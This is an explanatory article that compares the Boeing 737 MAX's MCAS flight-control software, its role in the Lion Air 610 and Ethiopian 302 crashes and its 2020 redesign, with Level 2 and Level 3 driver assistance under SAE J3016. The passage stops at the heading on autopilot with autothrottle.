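# Aircraft automation that overrides pilots compared with Level 2 and Level 3 driver assistance

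## What the aircraft and car systems do

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, is flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. In certain conditions it tilts part of the tail to push the nose down, without any action by the pilots. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crews tried to bring it up. Both aircraft crashed shortly after take-off. All 346 people on board died, 189 on the first flight and 157 on the second, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

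Many new cars also have software that works the controls while a human sits at them. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Since the two crashes, engineers, journalists and at least one member of the US Congress have compared such cars to the 737 MAX, usually as a warning. Whether the warning applies depends on how closely a driver supervising a Level 2 car resembles a pilot whose aircraft is running MCAS.

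### Pitch control in an airliner

Pitch is the movement of an aircraft's nose up or down. Two surfaces on the tail control it. The horizontal stabilizer is a small wing, and the elevator is a hinged flap along its rear edge. *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that when a pilot pulls back on the control column, the elevator's rear edge goes up, the air pushes the tail down and the nose rises. Pushing the column forward has the opposite effect.

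An aircraft will fly hands-off only within a narrow range of speed, power and attitude. Outside that range, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing on the column, which soon becomes tiring. Trim removes the need for that force. On a small aircraft, the pilot usually trims with a small tab on the elevator. On most jet transports, including the 737, a motor turns a long screw that pivots the whole stabilizer. The pilot uses the column to bring the nose to the right position, then trims until the force on the column is gone. The stabilizer stays in its new position when the pilot releases the trim switch. Because it is much larger than the elevator, the pilot may be unable to hold the nose up by pulling on the column if the stabilizer moves too far out of position.

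The other quantity that matters here is the angle of attack, which the FAA defines as the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord line, the line from its front edge to its rear edge. This angle differs from pitch. For example, an aircraft that is sinking with its nose level meets the air from below, so its angle of attack is larger than its pitch suggests. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that, the airflow separates from the top of the wing, lift drops and the wing stalls. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* explains that a wing stalls whenever it reaches the critical angle, whatever the speed, although people often think stalls result from flying too slowly. A tight turn can also cause the wing to reach that angle.

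Pilots lower the nose to prevent a stall or recover from one. A nose-down command is therefore correct when the angle of attack is too high, but dangerous when the aircraft is climbing normally at low altitude. Airliners measure the angle with small vanes on the sides of the fuselage, and software that relies on a vane cannot distinguish the two cases if the vane's reading is wrong.

### Three kinds of aircraft automation

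An autopilot flies the aircraft along a path. The pilot switches it on and gives it a task, such as holding an altitude or a heading. More advanced autopilots follow navigation signals. According to the FAA, pilots can disconnect an autopilot or override it by hand.

Stability augmentation changes how the aircraft responds and how the controls feel while the pilot is flying by hand. The pilot gives it no task. The 737 MAX and its predecessor, the 737 NG, both have such a function, called the speed trim system. When the airspeed departs from the speed the pilot has trimmed for, the system moves the stabilizer so that the pilot feels a definite push or pull on the column. Boeing added MCAS to this system because the MAX's engines, which are larger than the NG's and sit higher and farther forward, made the column feel lighter than certification rules allow near a stall and in hard manoeuvres.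 MCAS made the column heavier again with a small nose-down movement of the stabilizer. The FAA's review before the aircraft's return to service (FAA, 2020) classes MCAS as a "stability-augmentation system" that makes its commands "without pilot action".

Envelope protection is designed to keep an aircraft within its envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. Many jet transports have a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward as a stall approaches. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers convert the pilot's sidestick inputs into movements of the control surfaces. In normal operation, they do not carry out commands that would take the wing past its maximum angle of attack.

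MCAS probably does not belong in this last group, though press accounts often put it there. *Self-Driving Cars Could Become an Unexpected Victim of Boeing's Fatal 737 Max* (Beene, 2019), for example, described a system that pushes the nose down "to prevent a stall". The mistake is easy to make because MCAS lowers the nose at a high angle of attack, much as a stick pusher does. But the FAA reports that tests by Boeing and FAA staff confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall characteristics met the rules with and without MCAS, which would be surprising if MCAS were there to prevent stalls. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) also finds it "very plausible" that MCAS was not an anti-stall device, but it relies mainly on Boeing's statements, so the test results are better evidence. The distinction is still not entirely clear, since according to the NTSB,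 Boeing decided in 2016 to revise MCAS partly to improve the aircraft's behaviour in low-speed stalls and the pilot's ability to identify them.

The classification matters because engineers design envelope protection to resist a pilot who is about to exceed a limit, but design stability augmentation to make the aircraft easier to handle while the pilot remains in charge. MCAS was a form of stability augmentation, so it should not have opposed the pilots, but it did in both accidents.

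### Driver assistance in cars

Modern cars combine several functions that work the steering, brakes or engine. Five of them bear on the comparison.

| Function | What it works | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Engine power and brakes | Continuously, once the driver switches it on; it holds a set speed and a distance to the car in front |
| Lane centring | Steering | Continuously, once the driver switches it on; it keeps the car in the middle of its lane |
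| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes | Briefly, when sensors detect an imminent collision |
| Lane-keeping assistance | Steering, or the brakes on one side | Briefly, when the car drifts towards or over a lane line |
| Electronic stability control | Brakes on single wheels, and engine power | Briefly, when the car starts to skid or turns more or less sharply than the driver is steering |

Manufacturers' names don't reliably indicate which of these a car has. "Lane keeping" in a brochure may mean continuous steering, a brief steering correction when the car reaches the lane line, or only a warning sound.

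A typical Level 2 system combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The engineering body SAE International defines the levels in its J3016 standard. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed continuously while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for responding to events. At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, and the user must take over when it issues a request. *Certified to Drive* (Mukherjee, Parekh and Tayal, 2025), a policy paper on driver training, lists Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise among the systems that need a driver's active oversight. It also lists BMW's Personal Pilot L3, although "L3" stands for Level 3, where the user need not watch the road until the system issues a takeover request.

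The car functions correspond roughly to the aircraft ones. A Level 2 system is closest to an autopilot, because the human switches it on, gives it a speed to hold, and can cancel it. Automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance resemble envelope protection in that they act when the car reaches a limit. Electronic stability control resembles stability augmentation, running in the background while the driver steers, and most drivers never think about it. If this rough comparison is right, the closest equivalent to MCAS in an ordinary car is stability control, rather than the Level 2 system that people usually mention alongside it.

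### Where the comparison came from

Comparisons between cockpits and automated cars predate MCAS. Norman (2016), in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, traces the underlying argument to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of automation". Norman, a design researcher, was introducing a paper of the same title that he wrote with Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist. They warned that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods. Pilots had faced this problem decades earlier, but they were highly trained and usually had more time to recover.

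These researchers had the aircraft autopilot in mind. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, Casner said, "Cars in 2017 equal airplanes in 1983." Casner explained that airliners had "the full package" by 1983, meaning automatic flight from just after take-off up to and including landing. Tesla drew the same parallel to reassure people, likening its Autopilot to the systems that pilots use in clear conditions. Casner objected that an airliner's crew has minutes to sort out a problem at cruising height, while a driver on a road does not.

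One example in the 2016 paper did involve a struggle between crew and machine, but the paper wrongly described it. It presented the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 on a demonstration flight as a fight for control that the automation won. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who had also been Airbus's chief product safety officer, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown the aircraft so low and with so little energy that it could not clear the trees. Norman published a correction and an apology, and added that the paper's argument was unaffected. That is fair, because the argument is about attention and does not depend on aircraft overriding their pilots. For the same reason, this early work offers little direct guidance on MCAS, which operated only when the autopilot was off and a pilot was flying by hand.

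After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the comparison shifted to the 737 MAX itself. Axios' *Too much computer* (2019), published four days after the crash, when the cause was still unknown, reported the view of Mark Rosekind, a former head of the US road safety regulator then working for the self-driving car company Zoox. He said the crash was probably a case of "mode confusion", in which a pilot or driver does not understand what the machine is doing and ends up fighting it. A Slate article, excerpted in London Reconnections' *Autonomous surprises in Boeing 737 MAX & in cars*, discussed the crashes alongside a survey in which some 40 percent of American drivers said their own cars' assistance features had surprised them. What the 737 MAX crews faced was closer to surprise than to inattention, but the survey figure covers every sort of unexpected behaviour, most of it presumably harmless.

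Other writers used the crashes to draw lessons about handing control back to a human. John McDermid, who directs a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, argued in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) that MCAS was in effect autonomous, whatever Boeing had intended. He added that pilots can take over from such a system only if they have the knowledge and time to do so. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists MCAS and a fatal 2016 Tesla crash under "excessive automation". Mukherjee and colleagues use the 737 MAX to argue for training drivers.

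Much of the commentary was about institutions, so it hardly matters there whether the technologies are alike. Representative David Price, whom Beene quotes, doubted that the US Transportation Department had the expertise to regulate automated vehicles. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in Stanford CIS's *What the autonomous vehicles industry should learn from the Boeing 737 Max*, asked whether the companies and regulators behind such vehicles deserve trust. Abuelsamid (2019), in *The Navigator*, a column in an SAE magazine, pointed to how Boeing had validated its automation and to the training of the people who operated it. Yoshida (2019), in *Boeing's B737 Max and Automotive 'Autopilot'*, thought the crashes should "absolutely" alarm the car industry but also called the technologies "neither similar nor easily comparable". In the same article, the engineer Phil Koopman compared an aviation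 autopilot with an automotive one, but MCAS was not an autopilot of either kind.

The analogy between aircraft automation and driver assistance has often rested on the wrong aircraft system, or on no particular system. A stronger version compares MCAS on the 737 MAX with Level 2 driver assistance. Whether or not MCAS resembles an autopilot, in both cases software and a human work the same controls at the same time, and the designers rely on the human to catch the software's errors.

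The NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Partly for that reason, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Level 2 driver assistance also relies on a human, by definition.

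People have died in both aircraft and cars when the human did not, or could not, correct the system's error. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on the two flights that crashed and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. In the 2016 Tesla crash, according to Scientific American, Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry turning across the car's path, and Tesla said the driver did not notice it in time either. McDermid applies the ethical principle that "ought implies can" to the pilots: if safety depends on their overriding a system, its designers must make sure they are able to. A carmaker that relies on a driver to supervise takes on the same obligation.

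## How MCAS worked, failed and was redesigned

The light column feel that MCAS was meant to correct came largely from the nacelles, the casings around the engines. At a high angle of attack, the nacelles generate lift. Because they sit far forward, this lift acts ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity and pushes the nose up.

The NTSB reports that Boeing found the effect through testing and analysis during preliminary design. It appeared at high angles of attack and moderate Mach numbers (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound). Boeing studied several remedies, then changed some of the aircraft's aerodynamics and added MCAS.

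In a steep turn, MCAS works slightly against the pilot, who has to pull harder to hold the turn. Once the pilot levels out, MCAS moves the stabilizer back. The FAA notes that the 737 MAX does not normally fly in these conditions, so most crews would probably never have triggered MCAS in ordinary service. But the aircraft could not meet the rules without MCAS, and Boeing had not proposed a substitute by 2020, so the redesign kept the function.

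### From high speed to low speed

In Boeing's early design, MCAS worked only at high speed, and one activation could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low Mach numbers and raised the maximum movement per activation to 2.5 degrees.

The stabilizer has to move farther at lower speeds because the force on a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, it has to move about four times as far to have the same effect, and the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees is roughly fourfold. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the size of each command depended on the angle of attack as well as the Mach number. But it suggests that Boeing wanted a similar effect on a slower aircraft. The software still made smaller movements at higher speeds.

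The change was large relative to the stabilizer's range, though. The stabilizer can move about four degrees nose-down from neutral. A single activation would have used about a seventh of that range in the early version and could use more than half in the final version. According to the NTSB, Boeing reassessed the hazards in a motion simulator after revising MCAS in March 2016 and left its severity rating unchanged.

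### The original logic

The version of MCAS on the aircraft that crashed worked as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. (Flaps are panels on the wing that pilots extend for take-off and landing.)
2. One of the aircraft's two flight control computers ran MCAS on each flight, using only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side. The left computer took the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated.
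3. If the sensor reading went above a threshold, which varied with the Mach number, MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. A full command of 2.5 degrees took a little over nine seconds.
4. When the reading fell far enough below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its original position.
5. If a pilot used the electric trim switches at any time, MCAS stopped and the stabilizer followed the pilot's input.
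6. When the pilot released the switches, MCAS reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new nose-down command.

This sequence works well enough if the sensor is accurate. In a real high-speed turn, the angle of attack soon falls and step 4 undoes step 3. Boeing also assumed that a pilot who used the trim switches would keep using them until the aircraft was fully back in trim, so any new MCAS command would start from a balanced position.

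A sensor stuck at a high reading defeats both safeguards. The reading never falls, so MCAS never reverses the trim it has applied. Each time the pilot trims, even for a second, releasing the switch allows MCAS to act again. Pilots who made the natural correction of trimming against MCAS therefore faced a series of commands. By the FAA's account of the logic, they would have faced only one, of at most 2.5 degrees, if they had left the trim switches alone.

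The computers also had few ways to recognise a false reading. According to the FAA, the unit that processes the sensor's signal can detect an electrical fault, such as an open circuit, and will then stop marking the data as valid. But a bent vane or badly calibrated sensor still sends a normal electrical signal, so the unit passes on the wrong angle as valid. On the Ethiopian flight, the software acted on a left sensor reading that reached 74.5 degrees, far beyond any angle an airliner would experience in a normal climb.

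### What the pilots could do about it

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS, although it would have stopped most other unwanted nose-down trim. On all 737s, switches linked to the column interrupt any automatic or electric trim that opposes the pilot's movement. MCAS was meant to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing made it bypass the switch that responds to a pull. Pilots who pulled harder as the nose dropped could hold it up with the elevator for a time, but the stabilizer kept moving.

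The electric trim switches on each control wheel overrode MCAS for as long as the pilot held them and could fully reverse its movement of the stabilizer, but more slowly than MCAS had made it. In recorder data from both accidents, the switches moved the stabilizer about 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, compared with 0.27 for MCAS. A pilot therefore needed about four seconds of trimming to undo three seconds of MCAS.

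Pilots could disable MCAS for good only with the two cutout switches on the stand between them. The switches disconnect the motor that drives the stabilizer, which stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim. The stabilizer stays where it is, and the crew then has to move it by turning a wheel by hand. This becomes harder at high speed. When Boeing revised its checklists in 2020, it added a note that slowing down reduces the effort.

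Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would also have stopped MCAS. Neither was part of the emergency procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which instead required pilots to disengage the autopilot if it was on, hold the column firmly, set the switches to cutout and trim by hand.

### The three flights

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. According to the FAA, the replacement sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody detected the error. On the aircraft's next two flights, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right.

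The first of these flights left Denpasar for Jakarta that evening. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the whole flight. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the aircraft nose-down for 10 seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. After this had happened several more times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain set the switches to cutout. He returned them to normal, but the problem came back almost immediately, so he set them to cutout again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

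A different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning as flight 610. The stick shaker started again during take-off. About two minutes into the flight, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS could not act while the flaps were out, but after a couple of minutes the crew retracted them again. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of that decision, so they had probably not connected the flaps with the trim.

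MCAS activated more than 20 times in the following six minutes. The captain countered each command with nose-up trim, usually for several seconds, and kept the stabilizer close to where he needed it. About a minute before the recording ended, he handed control to the first officer. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left and right angle-of-attack sensors agreed during the take-off roll. Shortly after lift-off, the left reading climbed to 74.5 degrees while the right showed about 15. The last part of the climb took three-quarters of a second. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, gives the difference as 59 degrees, narrowing to 49 near the end of the flight.

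Investigators disagree about the cause. In its comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB said that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off, and that the Ethiopian investigators had left out evidence of this that it gave them. The Ethiopian report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), points to electrical and flight-control faults in the months before the crash and states that a bird strike cannot explain them. Even if that is true, a bird could still have struck the vane on the day of the crash. The sudden jump in the sensor's reading fits a broken vane well, although an electrical fault might also produce one.

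The false reading caused difficulty before MCAS activated. The crew engaged the autopilot about 40 seconds after the sensor failed. Using the left sensor's data, the aircraft's computers calculated a minimum safe speed above its actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The autopilot disconnected itself after 32 seconds. Four seconds later, the flaps were fully retracted and MCAS activated.

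The accident reports give the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, on a scale from 0 (fully nose-down) to 17 (fully nose-up), with neutral at 4. The positions below come from the Ethiopian report, except for the low point after the second activation, which is calculated from the trim rate and the seven seconds that MCAS ran.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
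| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up, about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command, about 7 seconds | About 0.4 (calculated) |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up, 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew sets the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command; the motor has no power | 2.3 |
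| 05:43:11 | Switches back to normal; two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches less than 40 seconds after MCAS first activated but still crashed, while the earlier Lion Air crew had used the same switches and landed. Part of the difference was the stabilizer's position when the crews used the switches. The Ethiopian captain's second trim input reversed the second MCAS command but not the first, so the switches left the stabilizer at 2.3 units, well below the 4.6 units at which MCAS had started.

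The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stop the aircraft from descending. The force averaged 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) over the next two and a half minutes. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. Meanwhile, the engines stayed near take-off power, and the speed rose past the aircraft's 340-knot limit.

The crew then returned the switches to normal, which restored their electric trim but also reconnected MCAS. They trimmed nose-up only twice, both times very briefly. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. The recording stopped 23 seconds later, with the nose more than 40 degrees below the horizon.

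### How the commands added up

Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a set amount from wherever it was at the time. The software did not check how far earlier commands had already moved it. If the stabilizer starts at position *s*, MCAS moves it nose-down by *m*, and the pilot trims it back by *p*, then the next command starts from:

*s* − *m* + *p*

If the pilot trims back the full amount, *p* equals *m* and the cycle can repeat without getting worse. If the pilot trims back less, the shortfall carries over. Suppose the stabilizer starts at 5.5 units and the pilot recovers one degree after each 2.5-degree command. It will be at 4.0 units after one cycle, 2.5 after two and 1.0 after three. If each command takes nine seconds, the pilot's trim five and the reset five, the three cycles take about a minute.

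The last minute of Lion Air 610 followed this pattern closely. When the first officer took over, he trimmed the stabilizer to 5.4 units. The table starts with the next MCAS command.

| Seconds elapsed | Trim input | Stabilizer position afterwards | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS nose-down, 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 8 | First officer nose-up, 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 15 | MCAS nose-down, 3 seconds, then first officer nose-up, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
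| 19 | First officer nose-up, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS nose-down, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
| 36 | First officer nose-up, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 43 | MCAS nose-down, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |

Over 47 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed it up for eight. The stabilizer moved a net 5.1 degrees, about twice as far as a single MCAS command could move it, and ended almost at its nose-down limit.

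The last column of the table shows how the first officer tried to compensate. As the stabilizer moves nose-down, the pilot has to pull harder and harder to deflect the elevator far enough the other way to cancel its effect. Eventually the elevator reaches its limit, or the pilot cannot pull any harder. The FAA concluded that repeated MCAS commands had moved the stabilizer too far for the crews to counter with the elevator alone.

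A given stabilizer movement has more effect at higher speed. The fourth command on Ethiopian 302 was only 1.3 degrees, probably because MCAS used smaller movements at high speed. But the stabilizer was already at 2.3 units, the aircraft was flying at about 367 knots, and the crew was pulling with about 100 pounds of force to stay level. Within seconds of the command, the nose was dropping and the crew could not raise it.

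### The 2020 redesign

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and cleared it to return to service in November 2020. Boeing made four main changes to the flight control software and also revised alerts, checklists and training.

| Fault in the original design | Change | What can no longer happen |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | The software compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree | One false high reading triggers MCAS |
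| Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS | MCAS activates once for each high-angle event | The pilot's own corrections lead to new commands |
| Each command ignored the movement already made | A limit on total nose-down movement | Commands add up until the elevator cannot compensate |
| A fault in one flight control computer could drive the stabilizer | Each computer checks the other's trim commands | Safety depends on how quickly the pilots react to such a fault |

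#### Two sensors

Both flight control computers now receive readings from both sensors. If the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system until the end of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees on the accident flights, so this change alone would probably have prevented MCAS from activating on any of the three flights.

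If the sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, the software uses the median of the two current readings and its previous result. For example, if the previous result was 4 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 9, the software uses 4, so a reading that flickers up and down has little effect.

With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but cannot always identify which reading is wrong, so it shuts MCAS off. If a sensor has an outright electrical failure, the software can identify it, and MCAS continues using the other sensor. A second, undetected fault on the same flight could then still trigger MCAS. The FAA considers this extremely improbable, and even then MCAS would make only one command, of at most 2.5 degrees.

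#### One activation

The pilots' trim switches no longer reset MCAS, which can activate again only after the angle of attack falls well below the threshold. A pilot who trims during an activation pauses it. MCAS may resume if the angle is still rising, but its nose-down movements during the event cannot add up to more than one full command. By comparison, in the last minute of Lion Air 610, MCAS ran for 23 seconds at 0.27 degrees per second and moved the stabilizer a total of about six degrees.

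Boeing also changed MCAS so that when the angle of attack falls, it returns the stabilizer to the position the pilot has chosen through trimming. That position may differ from where the stabilizer was before MCAS activated.

#### A limit that leaves the elevator enough control

The software now records the stabilizer's position when MCAS first activates. If repeated activations move the stabilizer too far from that position, the software disables MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. The limit leaves the pilots enough elevator control to hold the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the stabilizer ever to reach the limit.

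In a 2019 statement on the Lion Air investigation, Boeing described this as a maximum limit that pilots can override with the control column. Pulling the column does not switch MCAS off, because the new software still bypasses the column switch during an activation so that MCAS can trim against the pilot's pull. Pilots can now overcome that trim because the stabilizer stops while the elevator is still strong enough to counter it.

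#### A monitor across the two computers

The fourth change deals with a fault that played no part in either accident. While reviewing the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found that an extremely unlikely failure in a flight control computer could send false commands to the stabilizer, whether or not MCAS was involved. A crew would have had to react in time to keep the aircraft safe.

Both computers now calculate the trim command from the same data. If the command one computer sends differs from the other's calculation for a total of one second, the other computer takes over the speed trim system and blocks the first one's commands. At MCAS's trim rate, the stabilizer would move about a quarter of a degree in that second.

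## Where MCAS falls in the SAE levels

In a rough comparison by function, stability control is the closest thing to MCAS in an ordinary car. SAE's J3016 standard allows a stricter comparison because it assigns functions to levels using a fixed set of questions. The standard covers only motor vehicles on roads, so applying it to an aircraft is an analogy, and some of its terms need translating.

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014. It largely adopted the levels already set out by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) and added a sixth, full automation, at the top. SAE wrote the current edition, *J3016* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes an equivalent text as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

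A revision is under way but has not replaced the 2021 edition. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in August 2023 to produce a successor. In July 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as published, and in September the British standards body BSI listed it as "Current, Under Review". *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of the levels, calls J3016 "today's prevalent taxonomy".

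### The terms

The dynamic driving task is all the real-time work of driving in traffic. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* divides it into six parts:

- steering;
- accelerating and braking;
- watching the road, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing to respond;
- carrying out the response;
- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking;
- making the car noticeable with lights, signals and the horn.

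Deciding where to go, when to leave and which route to take is not part of the task.

"Object and event detection and response" means watching the road and responding to what happens there, such as noticing a lorry turning across the road and braking for it. A Level 2 system does part of this, since it has to detect the lane lines and the car in front, but the driver has to watch for and respond to events the system cannot recognise.

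Fallback is the response when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. Either somebody takes over the driving, or the car comes to a stable stop, known in the standard as a minimal risk condition. For example, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams might reach a crash scene it cannot handle and issue a request to intervene, after which the user steers around the scene. A Level 4 car that develops a fault in a city centre would instead pull over, park and summon help on its own.

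The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer built the feature. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and clear lane markings.

### The questions that assign a level

With these terms, a feature's level follows from up to five questions:

1. Does the feature steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is Level 1.
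3. Does it also do all the detecting of and responding to objects and events? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

Each feature gets exactly one level. Some suppliers advertise "Level 2-Plus" systems, but Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, rejected the label in a 2021 interview with SAE International: "There are no in-betweens!" Her example was General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. It is Level 2 because it does not detect and respond to everything, so the driver has to be ready to take over without notice, for instance when another car cuts in.

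SAE International compares a Level 3 request to intervene with a fire alarm, which a person can react to without having been watching it.

SAE levels apply to individual features rather than whole vehicles. One car might have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway system at Level 2 and a parking system at Level 4, and it is at Level 0 when the driver has switched all of them off. The 737 MAX as a whole therefore has no level, so its autopilot and MCAS each need their own classification.

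### Levels describe the design

The answers to the five questions come from the manufacturer's design and user instructions. SAE International says that no practical set of tests could establish a feature's level, so manufacturers assign it.

A level therefore describes the human's expected role, whatever the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still expected to watch it, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still expected to respond to its requests to intervene. The level also describes the machine's intended role, so a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 5 system does not drop to Level 4 because it encounters one road it cannot handle.

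A J3016-style classification of MCAS has to start from the behaviour Boeing intended, which was very different from what MCAS did on the accident flights. Boeing intended MCAS to move the stabilizer nose-down in a hard manoeuvre and reverse the movement afterwards, with the pilot flying the aircraft throughout.

### Why emergency braking has no level of its own

A Level 0 car can contain a good deal of automatic equipment, even though the level is called "No Driving Automation". J3016 leaves electronic stability control, automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance out of its higher levels because they provide only "momentary intervention during potentially hazardous situations". It treats anti-lock brakes the same way. The reason is that these systems do not change the driver's role. If a car brakes for a pedestrian, for example, the driver is still driving afterwards.

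SAE International distinguishes sustained from momentary operation by how a system deals with external events, such as other vehicles, lane markings and traffic signs, rather than by how long it runs. A sustained system responds to these events and keeps working between them. Adaptive cruise control qualifies because it holds a speed on an empty road and slows down when a car appears ahead. Emergency braking does not qualify because it does nothing between emergencies. Conventional cruise control can run for hours, but it does not qualify either because it does not respond to the car in front.

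Lane-keeping assistance is easy to misclassify. Kim and colleagues put it at Level 1 alongside adaptive cruise control, contrary to the standard. But they describe it as helping the driver to keep the car centred in its lane, which is lane centring, a Level 1 feature. They probably differ from the standard over the name more than the function.

### Four aircraft functions

The questions can apply to an aircraft if steering is taken to mean control of the flight path, and speed control to mean control of engine thrust. The fit is imperfect because raising the nose affects both height and speed. External events in the air include other aircraft, storms and high ground. Air traffic controllers also do some of the monitoring, a role with no close equivalent on the road.

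| Function | Who switches it on | Sustained control of path and speed | Who watches for events and responds | Level, by analogy | Closest car function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Nobody | Neither | Crew | 0 | Electronic stability control |
| Airbus angle-of-attack protection | Nobody | Neither | Crew | 0 | Lane-keeping assistance |
| Autopilot with autothrottle | Crew | Both | Crew | 2 | Adaptive cruise control with lane centring |
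| Automatic landing | Crew | Both | Crew | 2 | Supervised automatic parking |

#### MCAS

MCAS would be Level 0 on the SAE scale because it did not provide sustained control of the aircraft's motion. It moved one control surface when the angle of attack was high and otherwise did nothing. The pilot chose the flight path, flew it by hand and did everything else.

Two design features clearly separate MCAS from a Level 2 system. First, it worked only in manual flight, when the pilot had not handed over any control, whereas a Level 2 driver hands over steering and speed control and then supervises. Second, pilots did not decide when to engage or disengage MCAS, as a Level 2 driver does under J3016.

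MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off, so the 737 MAX could not be in a state resembling Level 2 while MCAS was acting. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, MCAS began acting four seconds after the autopilot disengaged.

Stability control and lane-keeping assistance each resemble MCAS in a different way. Stability control monitors the car's own motion through sensors for wheel speed and rotation, much as MCAS monitored the angle of the airflow. Lane-keeping assistance tracks lane lines outside the car, but it often acts through the steering, so the driver can feel it pushing against the wheel, just as pilots could feel MCAS through the control they were holding. Stability control is the better match overall, because both systems manage how the vehicle handles rather than where it is.

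#### Airbus angle-of-attack protection

The computers on Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners are always running, but the pilot still decides where the aircraft goes, so they are not an autopilot. Their angle-of-attack protection takes effect only near the maximum angle.

The function is therefore Level 0, like MCAS, even though it enforces a limit on the pilot and MCAS was supposed to improve the feel of the controls. It is a better example than MCAS of what J3016 calls an active safety system, because its purpose is to prevent a stall.

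#### Autopilot with autothrottle

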